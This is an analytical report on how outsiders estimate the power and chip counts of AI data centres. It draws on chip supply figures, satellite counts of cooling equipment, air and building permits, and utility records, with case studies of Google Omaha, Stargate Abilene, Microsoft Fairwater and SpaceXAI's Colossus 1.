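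To estimate power from chip counts, De Vries-Gao multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, which gave 3.8 gigawatts for all the Nvidia and AMD chips made in 2023 and 2024. Those two companies used only 57% of the wafers. If the other buyers' chips need as much power per wafer, the total rises to 6.7 gigawatts, and adding 79% for the rest of the server brings the rated power to 12.0. If the hardware averages 65% of its rated power and the PUE is 1.2, the actual demand is 9.4 gigawatts, or 5.3 for Nvidia and AMD alone. De Vries-Gao gives the result as 5.3 to 9.4 gigawatts, but this range isn't a margin of error, because its two ends describe different sets of chips.

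The upper end is less certain because Google does not publish the size or power of its chips in enough detail to check the scaling.

The two methods agree about as well as could be expected for individual chip types. De Vries-Gao cautiously assumed seven Blackwells per wafer, half of what Morgan Stanley analysts expected, and estimated 301,000 for 2024. That is within the 260,000 to 330,000 implied by Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2025, although the periods do not match exactly. For Hopper, the wafer method gives 4.1 million over two years, including versions for China. Subtracting the roughly one million chips that analysts think Nvidia sold to China in 2024 leaves about three million, while Nvidia reported four million outside China by October 2025. Sales in 2025 could plausibly explain the difference, since Nvidia was still selling Hoppers that year.

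De Vries-Gao projected that if TSMC doubled its capacity again, AI systems made since 2023 could demand 23 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold by then would need about 30 gigawatts. The first figure is average demand and the second is facility power at full load, so the first must be divided by 0.65 to convert it to full load before the two can be compared.

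| All AI chips, end of 2025 | De Vries-Gao, from packaging | Epoch AI, from sales |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips alone | 16 GW | 12 GW |
| Multiplier for servers, cooling and the rest | 2.15 | 2.5 |
| Facility power | 35 GW | 30 GW |

The totals are within 20% of each other, partly by luck. The packaging method gives a third more chip power, but a lower multiplier offsets part of the difference. De Vries-Gao was also projecting a year that had barely begun. Doubling the 2024 capacity gives about 655,000 wafers, but Epoch AI later put the supply available for chips shipped in 2025 at 580,000 to 625,000.

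Epoch AI has also worked backwards from its sales figures to the number of wafers used. It found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the 2025 supply, counting the chips that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. This limits how much the sales figures could understate production, because if the four companies had made a fifth more chips than Epoch AI estimates, they would have needed more packaging than existed. However, TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so both methods rely on estimates from analysts and the trade press, and the check is only as reliable as those estimates.

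### The world total as a ceiling

Thirty gigawatts is about the peak demand of New York State. The estimate is high even for an upper limit, because Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 here, while the constants it uses for individual sites imply a factor between 2.1 and 2.4. That lower factor would give 25 to 29 gigawatts. Real demand is lower still, since chips seldom draw their rated power.

OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. An internal OpenAI memo, quoted in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Together they are about 11% of the ceiling, so both figures pass. But the test is weak, because a figure twice as high from OpenAI would also have passed.

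Comparing capacity with spending is a more demanding check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts OpenAI's gigawatt figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI got the same mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling some months earlier. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which Epoch AI finds would pay for roughly the same amount of computing power at plausible rental prices. An OpenAI figure that was double the true capacity would have failed this check.

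Plans for the next two years also pass the ceiling test. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Its power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold, because newer chips do more per watt. If the world's chips improve at the same rate, 2.6-fold annual growth in computing capacity would roughly double their power capacity each year, from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 120 at the end of 2027. Twelve gigawatts for OpenAI would be a tenth of that. Chip supply is therefore no reason to reject the plan, though OpenAI may still fail to find the money, buildings or electricity.

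The ceiling is more useful for checking the total of many claims, such as the growth in demand that US utilities expect from data centres. In a July 2025 report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, the consultancy London Economics International calculated that the US forecasts would require about 90% of the world's new chip supply through 2030. Since the US accounted for less than half of world chip demand, it concluded that the forecasts were too high.

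The approach is sound, but "less than half" is too low for AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China. A forecast that requires a 90% US share still looks too high, but by much less. The answer also depends on how fast chip production grows until 2030, and small differences in annual growth become large over five years. The comparison is a good reason to suspect that utilities have counted some projects that nobody will build, but it can't show how many.

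The upper limit on present use is more certain. At the end of 2025, US data centres could not have drawn much more than about 22 gigawatts for AI (72 percent of 30 gigawatts), even if every chip had been installed and running at full load.

### Chips sold and chips running

Many of those chips were not installed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that Microsoft was now short of finished buildings with power rather than chips, and could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. He did not say how many.

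The remark added to a debate over whether the industry was stockpiling hardware it could not use. Rapid growth can explain part of the idle stock. When the stock of chips triples every year, as it did in 2025, a large share of it is always new. If chips take *t* years to go from sale to service, the share not yet running is 1 − 3^(−*t*). A delay of one quarter leaves 24% of all chips idle, and a delay of two quarters leaves 42%, even if no one is hoarding.

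Epoch AI's figures show the same effect. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. In power terms the ceiling falls from 30 gigawatts to roughly 24 or 18. (The true figures would be slightly higher, because the chips still waiting are the newest and need the least power for their capacity.)

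Epoch AI normally assumes a delay of one quarter between a chip's sale and its use. The best evidence for this comes from CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs. In May 2025 it reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. These figures may understate the usual delay, because CoreWeave's business is installing GPUs quickly and it counts from delivery, while Nvidia may record a sale earlier, when it ships GPUs to a company that builds them into servers. Liquid cooling may have added to the delay for the first GB200 racks. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* mentions reports of leaks and overheating, though much of this is rumour.

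However, customers have been competing for every working chip. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026. Amazon told investors in February that customers had taken all of its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing capacity from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. This is hard to reconcile with a glut caused by weak demand.

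The rise in rental prices is still compatible with Nadella's complaint. Prices can rise while unpowered chips accumulate, because chips in a warehouse do nothing to relieve a shortage of chips in service. The rise shows that owners have a strong reason to install their chips, but it doesn't show how many owners can. A delay of one to two quarters seems a fair assumption for the industry, and a company that is short of power may take longer.

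A company could accurately report that it had bought 500,000 GPUs when only 300,000 of them were running, so checking its figures requires separate evidence for the purchase total and the capacity total.

### The chips that nobody has located

In principle, one could check a company's total by adding up its known sites, but many sites are not in the available data. Epoch AI's site database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%), so 21% to 70% is probably missing from it. An earlier dataset of AI computing clusters, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10% to 20%.

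The interval is wide partly because the 46% is a ratio of two estimates, the capacity of the mapped sites and the capacity of all chips sold. The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and many with less than 100 megawatts. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any cooling equipment that a satellite could see.

The known sites therefore set a minimum for a company's total. If they add up to two gigawatts and the company says it has four, the company may be exaggerating, or its share of unmapped capacity may just be average. Scaling up from the known sites is risky, as Epoch AI found with Amazon. It estimated that two large campuses held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, guessed what share of Amazon's chips that was, and published a total of 2.5 million in January 2026. A month later Amazon put the total at 1.4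 million, which meant the campuses held about three quarters of the chips, a far larger share than Epoch AI had assumed.

Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure. It had already called its Amazon estimates the least certain in the database, and its revised calculation gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which does include the true number. But a reader who had checked Amazon's announcement against the January estimate would have thought that Amazon was understating its chip count by almost half.

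The gap matters more for some companies than for others. SpaceXAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Colossus data centres at the end of 2025, out of an estimated total of 600,000 to 700,000, so checking those two sites covers most of its computing power. For Anthropic, the largest known campus held about 500,000 out of a million or more, and the rest was spread across rented space at Amazon and Google whose location is often secret.

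## Estimating a site's power from its cooling equipment and building permits

When an owner publishes neither the chips nor the megawatts at a site, outsiders can often estimate its power from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a building that draws 100 megawatts has to remove about 100 megawatts of heat. The cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI researcher Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group wants to know a site's power before anything else, often has little information about it, and finds cooling a useful clue.

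The power of an AI data centre is easier to estimate from its cooling equipment than that of an older one, which can manage with large fans and air conditioning. As Epoch AI describes it, liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries the heat out of the building. An evaporative cooling tower or an air-cooled chiller then usually releases the heat into the air. The tower cools the warm water by letting some of it evaporate. The chiller works like a refrigerator, with large fans that draw air over its hot coils, and evaporates no water. An analyst has to tell the two apart, because a fan on a tower can remove several times as much heat as a fan of the same size that only blows dry air.

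### From a satellite image to megawatts

Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, and has spotted a few in satellite images while researching nearby sites. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, it looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised buildings of the same design as those at an Amazon site it knew in Indiana. Rows of cooling units, a line of backup generators and a substation next door distinguish a data centre from a large warehouse, which can look similar from above. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images for its data centre model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

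The next step is to identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. This requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are too coarse for counting fans, but they are taken often enough to help date when land was cleared and roofs were completed. At Stargate Abilene, sharper images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI recognised as air-cooled chillers.

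Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. It collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Towers and chillers have separate equations. One more step leads to IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

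Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE then gives facility power, as it does when the number of chips is known. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* gives a rule of thumb that the cooling system itself uses 60% to 80% of the electricity that doesn't go to IT equipment. At a peak PUE of 1.4, everything other than IT uses 40% as much power as the IT equipment. Electrical losses, lighting and the rest would then come to 8% to 16% of IT power, and the overhead would be roughly between 1.08 and 1.16. At a peak PUE of 1.2, it would be between 1.04 and 1.08. A mistake in this factor therefore matters much less than a mistake about the cooling units.

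### Google's site in Omaha

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, allows an unusually direct test of the method because a permit states how much water its cooling towers circulate. The permit holder is Westwood Solutions LLC, so anyone searching the state's records for Google could easily miss the permit.

Nebraska's environmental regulator, then known as the NDEE, drafted the permit. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) lists 14 cooling towers on two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons of water a minute, for a total of 144,480. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

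144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

Epoch AI's model, working from towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, gives 210.5 megawatts. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

Epoch AI attributes both figures to the seven towers of one building, but the permit's total covers 14 towers on two buildings. If the model gave 210.5 megawatts for seven towers, its estimate would be too high by a factor of two. A mislabelled caption is more likely, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building, which is reasonable for a building with 106 megawatts of cooling but far too low for one with over 200.

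Even 106 megawatts is 1.34 times the IT power, which looks too high for a company whose peak PUE Epoch AI puts at 1.2. Most of the excess probably comes from the unit of measurement. A cooling tower ton is 25% larger than an ordinary ton of refrigeration, because a tower behind a chiller also removes the heat from the chiller's compressor. Excluding that heat, each building has about 85 megawatts of cooling for its equipment, 7% more than the IT power, which is within the range the SemiAnalysis rule gives for a PUE of 1.2.

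### What permits add

Most large data centres in the United States need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators emit pollutants. The permit application often lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. If the owner wants to keep the whole site running through a power cut, their total capacity should be at least the facility power.

The NDEE document for Omaha gives the fuel each engine burns at full load, not the electricity it produces. Together, the 81 main engines can burn fuel at a rate of 591 megawatts. If they turn 35% to 40% of that energy into electricity, which is typical for large diesel generators, they can supply 207 to 236 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the IT power of the two buildings at 158 megawatts, or 190 megawatts of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The generators could power the whole site with a modest reserve. An analyst who used only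 the generator data and didn't allow for a reserve would have overestimated the site's power by 9% to 25%.

Generators are a less reliable guide at the largest AI sites, where Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is increasingly much lower than peak load. Pollution limits are one likely reason. Google accepted a limit of 391,607 gallons of diesel a year at Omaha to stay in a less strict permit class. Running all the engines at full load would use that up in about 27 hours and emit about 72 tons of nitrogen oxides. At the same rate per megawatt, a gigawatt of generators would reach 100 tons, the threshold for a major federal permit, in roughly eight hours. A company that mainly trains models may also decide to let training stop in a power cut and resume it later from a saved copy, so that it needs backup only for things like storage, networking and pumps. Some sites can fall back on their own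 gas turbines, which also need air permits.

The type of permit also matters, because a construction permit can include generators that a company has not yet installed. Google's 2023 construction permit for Omaha allowed 176 main generators, but the 2025 operating permit covers only the 81 that Google had installed. Using the construction permit to estimate the existing site's backup capacity would have given more than double the actual figure.

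Construction permits are more useful as evidence of plans. In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed to allow 24 more towers and 76 more main generators at the site, according to its notice *Westwood Solutions LLC*. At seven towers per building, that is enough for three more buildings, with three towers left over. Epoch AI counts a third building as running since June 2026 and expects two more in 2028, which matches the notice if the 24 towers include the third building's.

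Building permits and similar filings can add blueprints, the number of buildings, the owner's name and a completion date. For Abilene's second building, a Texas filing gave December 24, 2025 as the expected completion date of the data halls, and satellite images taken three weeks after that date showed a finished building. But another filing listed Building 4 as due by late March 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* doesn't count it as operational until late May. Local governments also differ in how much of this material they make public.

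### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI compared six sources for the facility power of each building at Abilene, including company statements and results from the cooling and chip models. Their figures range from 139 to 190 megawatts. Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts because it judged that value the most trustworthy and consistent, rather than taking the midpoint of the range, which is about 165 megawatts.

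Several public facts support a figure near the low end. Crusoe, which developed the site, planned a 1.2-gigawatt campus with eight buildings, or 150 megawatts each. The site's two substations have capacities of 200 megawatts and one gigawatt, for the same total. The chip count fits best. Each building holds about 50,400 GPUs, and with 1.83 kilowatts of server power per GPU, an IT overhead of 1.14 and a peak PUE of 1.4, the formula gives 147 megawatts per building. Epoch AI probably gave that calculation the most weight, because it considers chip counts more reliable than cooling equipment.

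The same calculation gives 105 megawatts of IT power per building, or 843 for the campus. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, or 103 each. Epoch AI interprets this figure as IT power and lowered the campus total to 824 megawatts the following month, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

An error of 2% is impressive, but the comparison isn't a clean test of the method, because Crusoe had already reported 103 megawatts per building. It does show how much an estimate from a single source can depend on which source is used. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the highest of the six figures would give 136 megawatts of IT power, about a third more than Oracle's number, while the lowest would give 99 megawatts, only 4% less than Oracle's.

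### How accurate the cooling model is

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity of two sites, presumably including Omaha, and calls the model's results for both near-perfect. At other sites, it has compared the model's results with a reference value, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and they fall between 77% and 118% of the reference. Epoch AI had earlier said the differences were a factor of 1.5 or less.

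The range of 77% to 118% probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so errors at new sites are likely to be larger. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so when they disagree with the model, the error may be in the reference value, and both could be wrong even where they agree. A better test would use sites whose owners disclosed their cooling capacity only after Epoch AI had finalized the equations.

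The specifications can lead to bigger errors because the same chiller can remove very different amounts of heat depending on its fan speed and operating temperatures. Epoch AI found that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, presumably because operators tend to run similar equipment in similar ways.

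Epoch AI's broader estimate, that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, is more useful for checking a company's claim. Epoch AI put one of the Omaha buildings at 79 megawatts, so the true figure is probably between 56 and 111 megawatts, and a company's claim of 100 would be consistent with the estimate. At Colossus 2 in January 2026, Epoch AI saw cooling for about 350 megawatts while others spoke of a gigawatt, a gap well outside that margin of error.

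The other 20% should fall outside that range. Epoch AI covers 96 sites, so about 19 of its figures are probably off by more than a factor of 1.4. The combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts is more reliable than most of the individual site figures, as long as the errors are independent. But if the equation for one type of cooling tower is wrong, the figures for every site with that type will be wrong in the same direction.

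### Mistaking the type of cooling

Epoch AI's largest known error was at Fairwater, Microsoft's site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The group applied its cooling tower equation to the first building and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the building's fans belonged to air-cooled condensers rather than cooling towers.

The mistake is easy to reproduce. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, which blow air over metal fins. The water inside the fins circulates in a closed loop and doesn't evaporate. At Omaha, each 5.5-metre fan on a cooling tower handles about 7.6 megawatts of heat. If each of Microsoft's fans handled as much, together they would remove 1.3 gigawatts, or 1.6 if capacity grew in proportion to fan area. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*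 now gives the building 369 megawatts of IT power, which is about 440 megawatts of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate was therefore three to four times too high.

Epoch AI caught that error because the result was absurd, but a smaller one might have gone unnoticed. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that four buildings would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, with some using around a gigawatt each. It flagged these numbers as more speculative than its others. Epoch AI now projects 2.3 gigawatts of IT power for 11 buildings in 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts of facility power. Part of the change reflects a redesign, since satellite images from May 2026 show that Microsoft had regraded the land for a new layout. But the first building was already well advanced when Epoch AI published the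 earlier figure, so a redesign can't explain why Epoch AI now estimates that building's power at less than half a gigawatt. Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for this site.

Even a correct count of the large fans would miss some of Fairwater's load. About 10% of the site's capacity, mostly ordinary servers, uses outside air for cooling instead of the water loop. Lockwood, who has compiled technical details of the site, says storage and other non-GPU machines are in a separate air-cooled building.

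The power of Amazon's standard buildings is harder to estimate because they have no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's model doesn't cover them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power, but the omission matters for now because Amazon owns the largest site in the ranking. Rented chillers on trailers can complicate estimates at any company's site. They may arrive after one satellite image and leave before the next, and an analyst who sees them can't be sure whether they add to the permanent cooling or only stand in for equipment that isn't ready.

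### Spare capacity and cold weather

Operators size cooling for the hottest days and usually add spare units, so counting the equipment overstates the power the computers use. In cold weather, the count can instead understate it, because chillers and cooling towers can remove more heat. A site can therefore run more servers in January than its cooling could support in July. An owner in a hurry could install the chips first and add the remaining chillers before summer.

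A data centre's load is hard to judge from a photograph of its cooling towers. In January 2026, water vapour was rising from five of the seven towers at each of two buildings at Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* concludes that both buildings were running close to full capacity. That may be right if cold air allowed five towers to do the work of seven, or if two at each building were spares. But five out of seven is 71%, and data centres draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so the buildings may have been running at an ordinary load. Vapour is better evidence that a building is running at all, and Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* uses it that way for four buildings in Ohio.

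A third building at Council Bluffs had four cooling towers in January, with three more under construction. Epoch AI inferred from the gaps between them that Google could add more, but by July the building was running with seven, the same number as its neighbours. An estimate based only on the towers finished in January would have been 43% below the final capacity.

### Cooling with no chips behind it

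Builders generally install the cooling before the chips arrive. Epoch AI's record of Abilene in 2026 shows how far apart the two can be:

| Date | What was visible | IT power counted as operational |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Building 3 had all its cooling, Building 4 about 80% | 206 MW (Buildings 1–2) |
| March 24 | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete | 206 MW (Buildings 1–2) |
| May 23 | No new image; estimate based on an Oracle statement | 412 MW (Buildings 1–4) |
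| July 28 | Buildings 5–8 had roofs and complete structures | 412 MW (Buildings 1–4) |
| September 10 | No new image; Oracle reported six buildings delivered | 618 MW (Buildings 1–6) |
| November 1 | No new image; estimate based on earlier progress | 824 MW (Buildings 1–8) |

On January 15, the chillers in place could have served about 390 megawatts of IT equipment, nearly twice what was operating. Oracle confirmed on April 22 that the site's operational capacity was 200 megawatts. An estimate based on the chillers in January would therefore have overstated the site's operating capacity for months, even if the equipment count was correct.

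Epoch AI uses indirect evidence to estimate when installed equipment starts operating. By default, it assumes a building starts working 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet. It also considers the vehicles outside. In September 2025, Building 1 at Abilene had many neatly parked cars, while Building 2 still had trucks and construction equipment around it.

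This kind of inference can be off by months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's current timeline, the site did so around November 1. That date is also uncertain, because Oracle has given no date for the last two buildings and Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would take seven months, as Building 3 had from a similar stage. A quarter of the 824 megawatts listed as Abilene's current capacity is therefore based on an extrapolation.

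Cooling equipment gets warm only when it has heat to remove, so thermal cameras can help show whether a site's computers are running. SynMax, which sells monitoring of energy and construction projects, uses thermal images at Abilene to distinguish a building that merely has power from one whose GPUs are working. In August 2026, SynMax (2026) also flew a thermal drone over Fairwater, where an industry database still listed two halls as under construction two months after Microsoft had declared the facility fully operational. A thermal image is good evidence for the day it was taken, but a site can stop working afterwards. Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with its power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

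## Checking claims against utility and power-plant records

Chip counts and cooling equipment show how much power a site could use. The utility's meter records how much the site takes from the grid, but outsiders rarely see the readings. Most public utility records come from earlier steps in getting a grid connection, when the site may not have any servers yet.

### Five records, from weakest to strongest

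| Record | What it proves | Who publishes it | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load request | A developer asked for power at a site | Grid operators, mostly as regional totals | The developer's name, and its other candidate sites |
| Approved load | The utility agreed to supply some amount | Utility boards and state regulators | Conditions and start date |
| Service agreement | The customer signed a contract for power | Utilities and regulators, often with passages blacked out | Price, minimum payments, schedule |
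| Substation rating | The most that the grid connection can carry | Utilities and permit offices; satellites can see the equipment | How much of the rating is in use |
| Metered load | What the customer drew from the grid | Utilities, rarely | Nearly everything about a single customer |

A utility's approval of a load may not reveal the load's exact size. In August 2026, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that generates power for the Memphis region, approved a load of more than 100 megawatts for an affiliate of SpaceXAI. The board did not disclose the terms or the total, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), which relays a report in the Memphis Commercial Appeal. The total could be 110 megawatts or 900, so the approval is little help in checking a claim about the site's size.

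A service agreement is better evidence because it usually commits the customer to pay for a minimum amount of power, but it still describes a future load, which may take years to build up. A substation is physical equipment, but adding up its transformer ratings overstates the supply. The ratings are in megavolt-amperes, which come out slightly higher than the megawatts a site can use, and utilities often install a spare transformer.

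The last two records give a lower and an upper limit on a site's size. If the metered peak is 120 megawatts, the site has at least 120 megawatts of facility power, and if its substation is rated at 150 megawatts, it can't take more than about 150 from the grid. If the company says it is running 300 megawatts behind that substation, either it is exaggerating or it has another source of power.

### From monthly energy to power

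Utilities bill mainly for energy, so a figure that reaches the public is often in megawatt-hours per month. An average month has 730 hours, so for a site that used 73,000 megawatt-hours, the average power is:

73,000 MWh ÷ 730 h = 100 MW

February has only 672 hours, and the same bill would then mean an average of 109 megawatts.

Companies rarely state their average draw, so the next step is to estimate the peak by dividing the average by the load factor. For a full site in steady use, a load factor of 0.7 to 0.8 is a reasonable assumption:

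100 MW ÷ 0.8 = 125 MW

100 MW ÷ 0.7 ≈ 143 MW

The site's rated capacity is higher than its peak draw, since fully occupied sites peaked at 73% to 80% of rated capacity in simulations by Vercellino and colleagues. If the cooling load falls in proportion, a peak of 125 to 143 megawatts suggests a facility power of 156 to 196 megawatts. At the ratios Epoch AI uses for Colossus 1, that is enough for 80,000 to 117,000 H100s. A company could therefore truthfully report a capacity of nearly 200 megawatts for a site that draws 100 megawatts on average.

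This arithmetic doesn't work while a site is still adding computers. Epoch AI puts the IT power of Colossus 1 at 35 megawatts on August 11, 2024, and 139 megawatts on September 2. A bill for those weeks would average the low early use with the much higher later use, and dividing that average by 0.75 would give a peak far below the true one.

### Power that bypasses the meter

The bigger problem is that a utility's meter doesn't record the electricity a site generates for itself. Many developers now plan to use gas plants as their main supply because a grid connection takes too long. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that if developers build and run every gas plant announced for a US data centre site, the plants will add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions.

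Developers intend many of these plants to run only until the grid connection is ready. When a site switches to the grid, its metered load rises even if it has added no servers, so an analyst who relies only on the meter would mistake the switch for growth. Batteries can have the opposite effect, making the meter understate a site's peak demand by supplying part of the peak that the grid would otherwise have to meet. A July satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapack batteries at SpaceXAI's Memphis site, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*.

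Air permits, aerial photographs and thermal images can fill some of the gap. A permit lists the turbines a company may run, and an aerial photograph shows how many are on the site. Multiplying that number by each turbine's rated output gives the most they could generate, though some may be spares. A thermal image shows how many were hot when it was taken. None of these sources gives the megawatts generated. Records of gas deliveries would be better, since a turbine burns more gas as its output rises, but suppliers usually keep those confidential too.

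### Colossus 1 in 2024 and 2025

Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, shows how misleading the grid connection can be on its own. On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that a cluster of 100,000 H100s was online there. *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the announcement and an estimate from the city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), that the site would use up to 150 megawatts.

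When the site launched that July, the grid could supply only 7 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations from under‐reported power generators* (2025). xAI (now SpaceXAI) was waiting for TVA to approve at least 50 megawatts and for a 150-megawatt substation due by the end of the year. It brought in mobile gas turbines to make up the difference.

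The table compares the power the site needed with the power available to it. Rated facility power is Epoch AI's figure for IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The likely draw assumes 7.92 kilowatts per eight-GPU server, the Brookhaven figure for training a language model. The table assumes the turbines have an average rating of 12 megawatts.

| Date | GPUs | Rated facility power | Likely draw | Grid power | Turbines |
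|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 167–195 MW | 135–158 MW | 7 MW at launch | about 18, or 217 MW |
| April 2025 | 200,000 | 334–389 MW | 271–316 MW | 150 MW approved | 35, or 421 MW |
| August 2026 | 230,000 | 408–476 MW | 332–387 MW | under 160 MW, shared with Colossus 2 | 15 permitted in 2025, or 180 MW |

If the grid was still supplying 7 megawatts in September 2024, it could have powered only four or five thousand of the 100,000 GPUs, so checking the grid supply alone would have made Musk's claim look absurd. But with about 18 turbines, xAI had enough power for all of them. The figure of 18 is inferred from environmental campaigners' later statement that 35 turbines was nearly double the number previously known. The records show that the claim was physically possible, but not that every GPU was working that weekend.

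MLGW's figure of 150 megawatts was a good estimate of the power the site would draw in practice. It was 10% to 23% below the facility's rated power, so it would have understated the site's capacity. Tom's Hardware cites experts who put the need at 155 megawatts or more, and its own calculation leaves out lighting and air conditioning.

#### The turbine count

The turbines became a public dispute in April 2025, when the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) reported that aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, more than xAI had sought permits for. Data Center Dynamics reported that the group put the turbines' combined capacity at 422 megawatts.

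The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, responded that xAI had told him it was running only 15 of the turbines. The law center then had the site photographed again with a thermal camera. Its *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat. Its timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, dates the thermal images to April 24, a day before the public hearing on xAI's air permit.

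Fifteen turbines would have supplied about 180 megawatts. With 150 from the grid, the total would have been 330, slightly more than the likely draw. So the mayor's number was possible if the grid was delivering the full approved load. If it was delivering only 50 megawatts, xAI would have needed about 20 turbines. This calculation can't show which was the case without a meter reading.

The thermal images are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive either. Tom's Hardware found only eight bright hotspots in the published image. The rest were dimmer, so those turbines may have been idling or cooling down, and xAI may have been using them in shifts. Eight turbines at full output would generate about 96 megawatts, and 33 would generate nearly 400. The images make it unlikely that xAI was using only 15 turbines, but they leave the site's output uncertain by a factor of four.

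The law center was campaigning against the permit and later threatened to sue, so it had a reason to choose the most alarming interpretation. Its count of the turbines on site is much harder to dispute, since anyone can check it against a photograph.

Nor did the paperwork settle the matter. According to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*, the county health department held that xAI's temporary turbines needed no air permit. Willison (2025) quotes a webinar in which a speaker gave the same defence, that temporary sources can stay for up to 364 days a year without one. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* points out that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had long taken the opposite view. (Floodlight also used a thermal drone over the turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, which supply Colossus 2.)

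De Chant (2025), in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*, reported that the county granted a permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* notes that imaging showed 24 still on the site, so an analyst who relied on the permit would have missed nine. Relying on the construction permit for Google's Omaha site would instead have led to an overestimate. The Memphis permit also requires xAI to keep dated records of how it operates the turbines, which could eventually be better evidence than images from occasional flights.

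#### The grid supply in 2026

Colossus 1 later got more substations, and Epoch AI's timeline depends partly on when they seemed to be working. In September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its figure for the site's IT power from 340 to 268 megawatts, apparently because xAI had removed some chillers and a third substation wasn't connected to the building. It raised the figure back to 340 megawatts on November 7 because xAI expected the substation to supply power that autumn. A satellite image from February 2026 showed the connecting cables in place.

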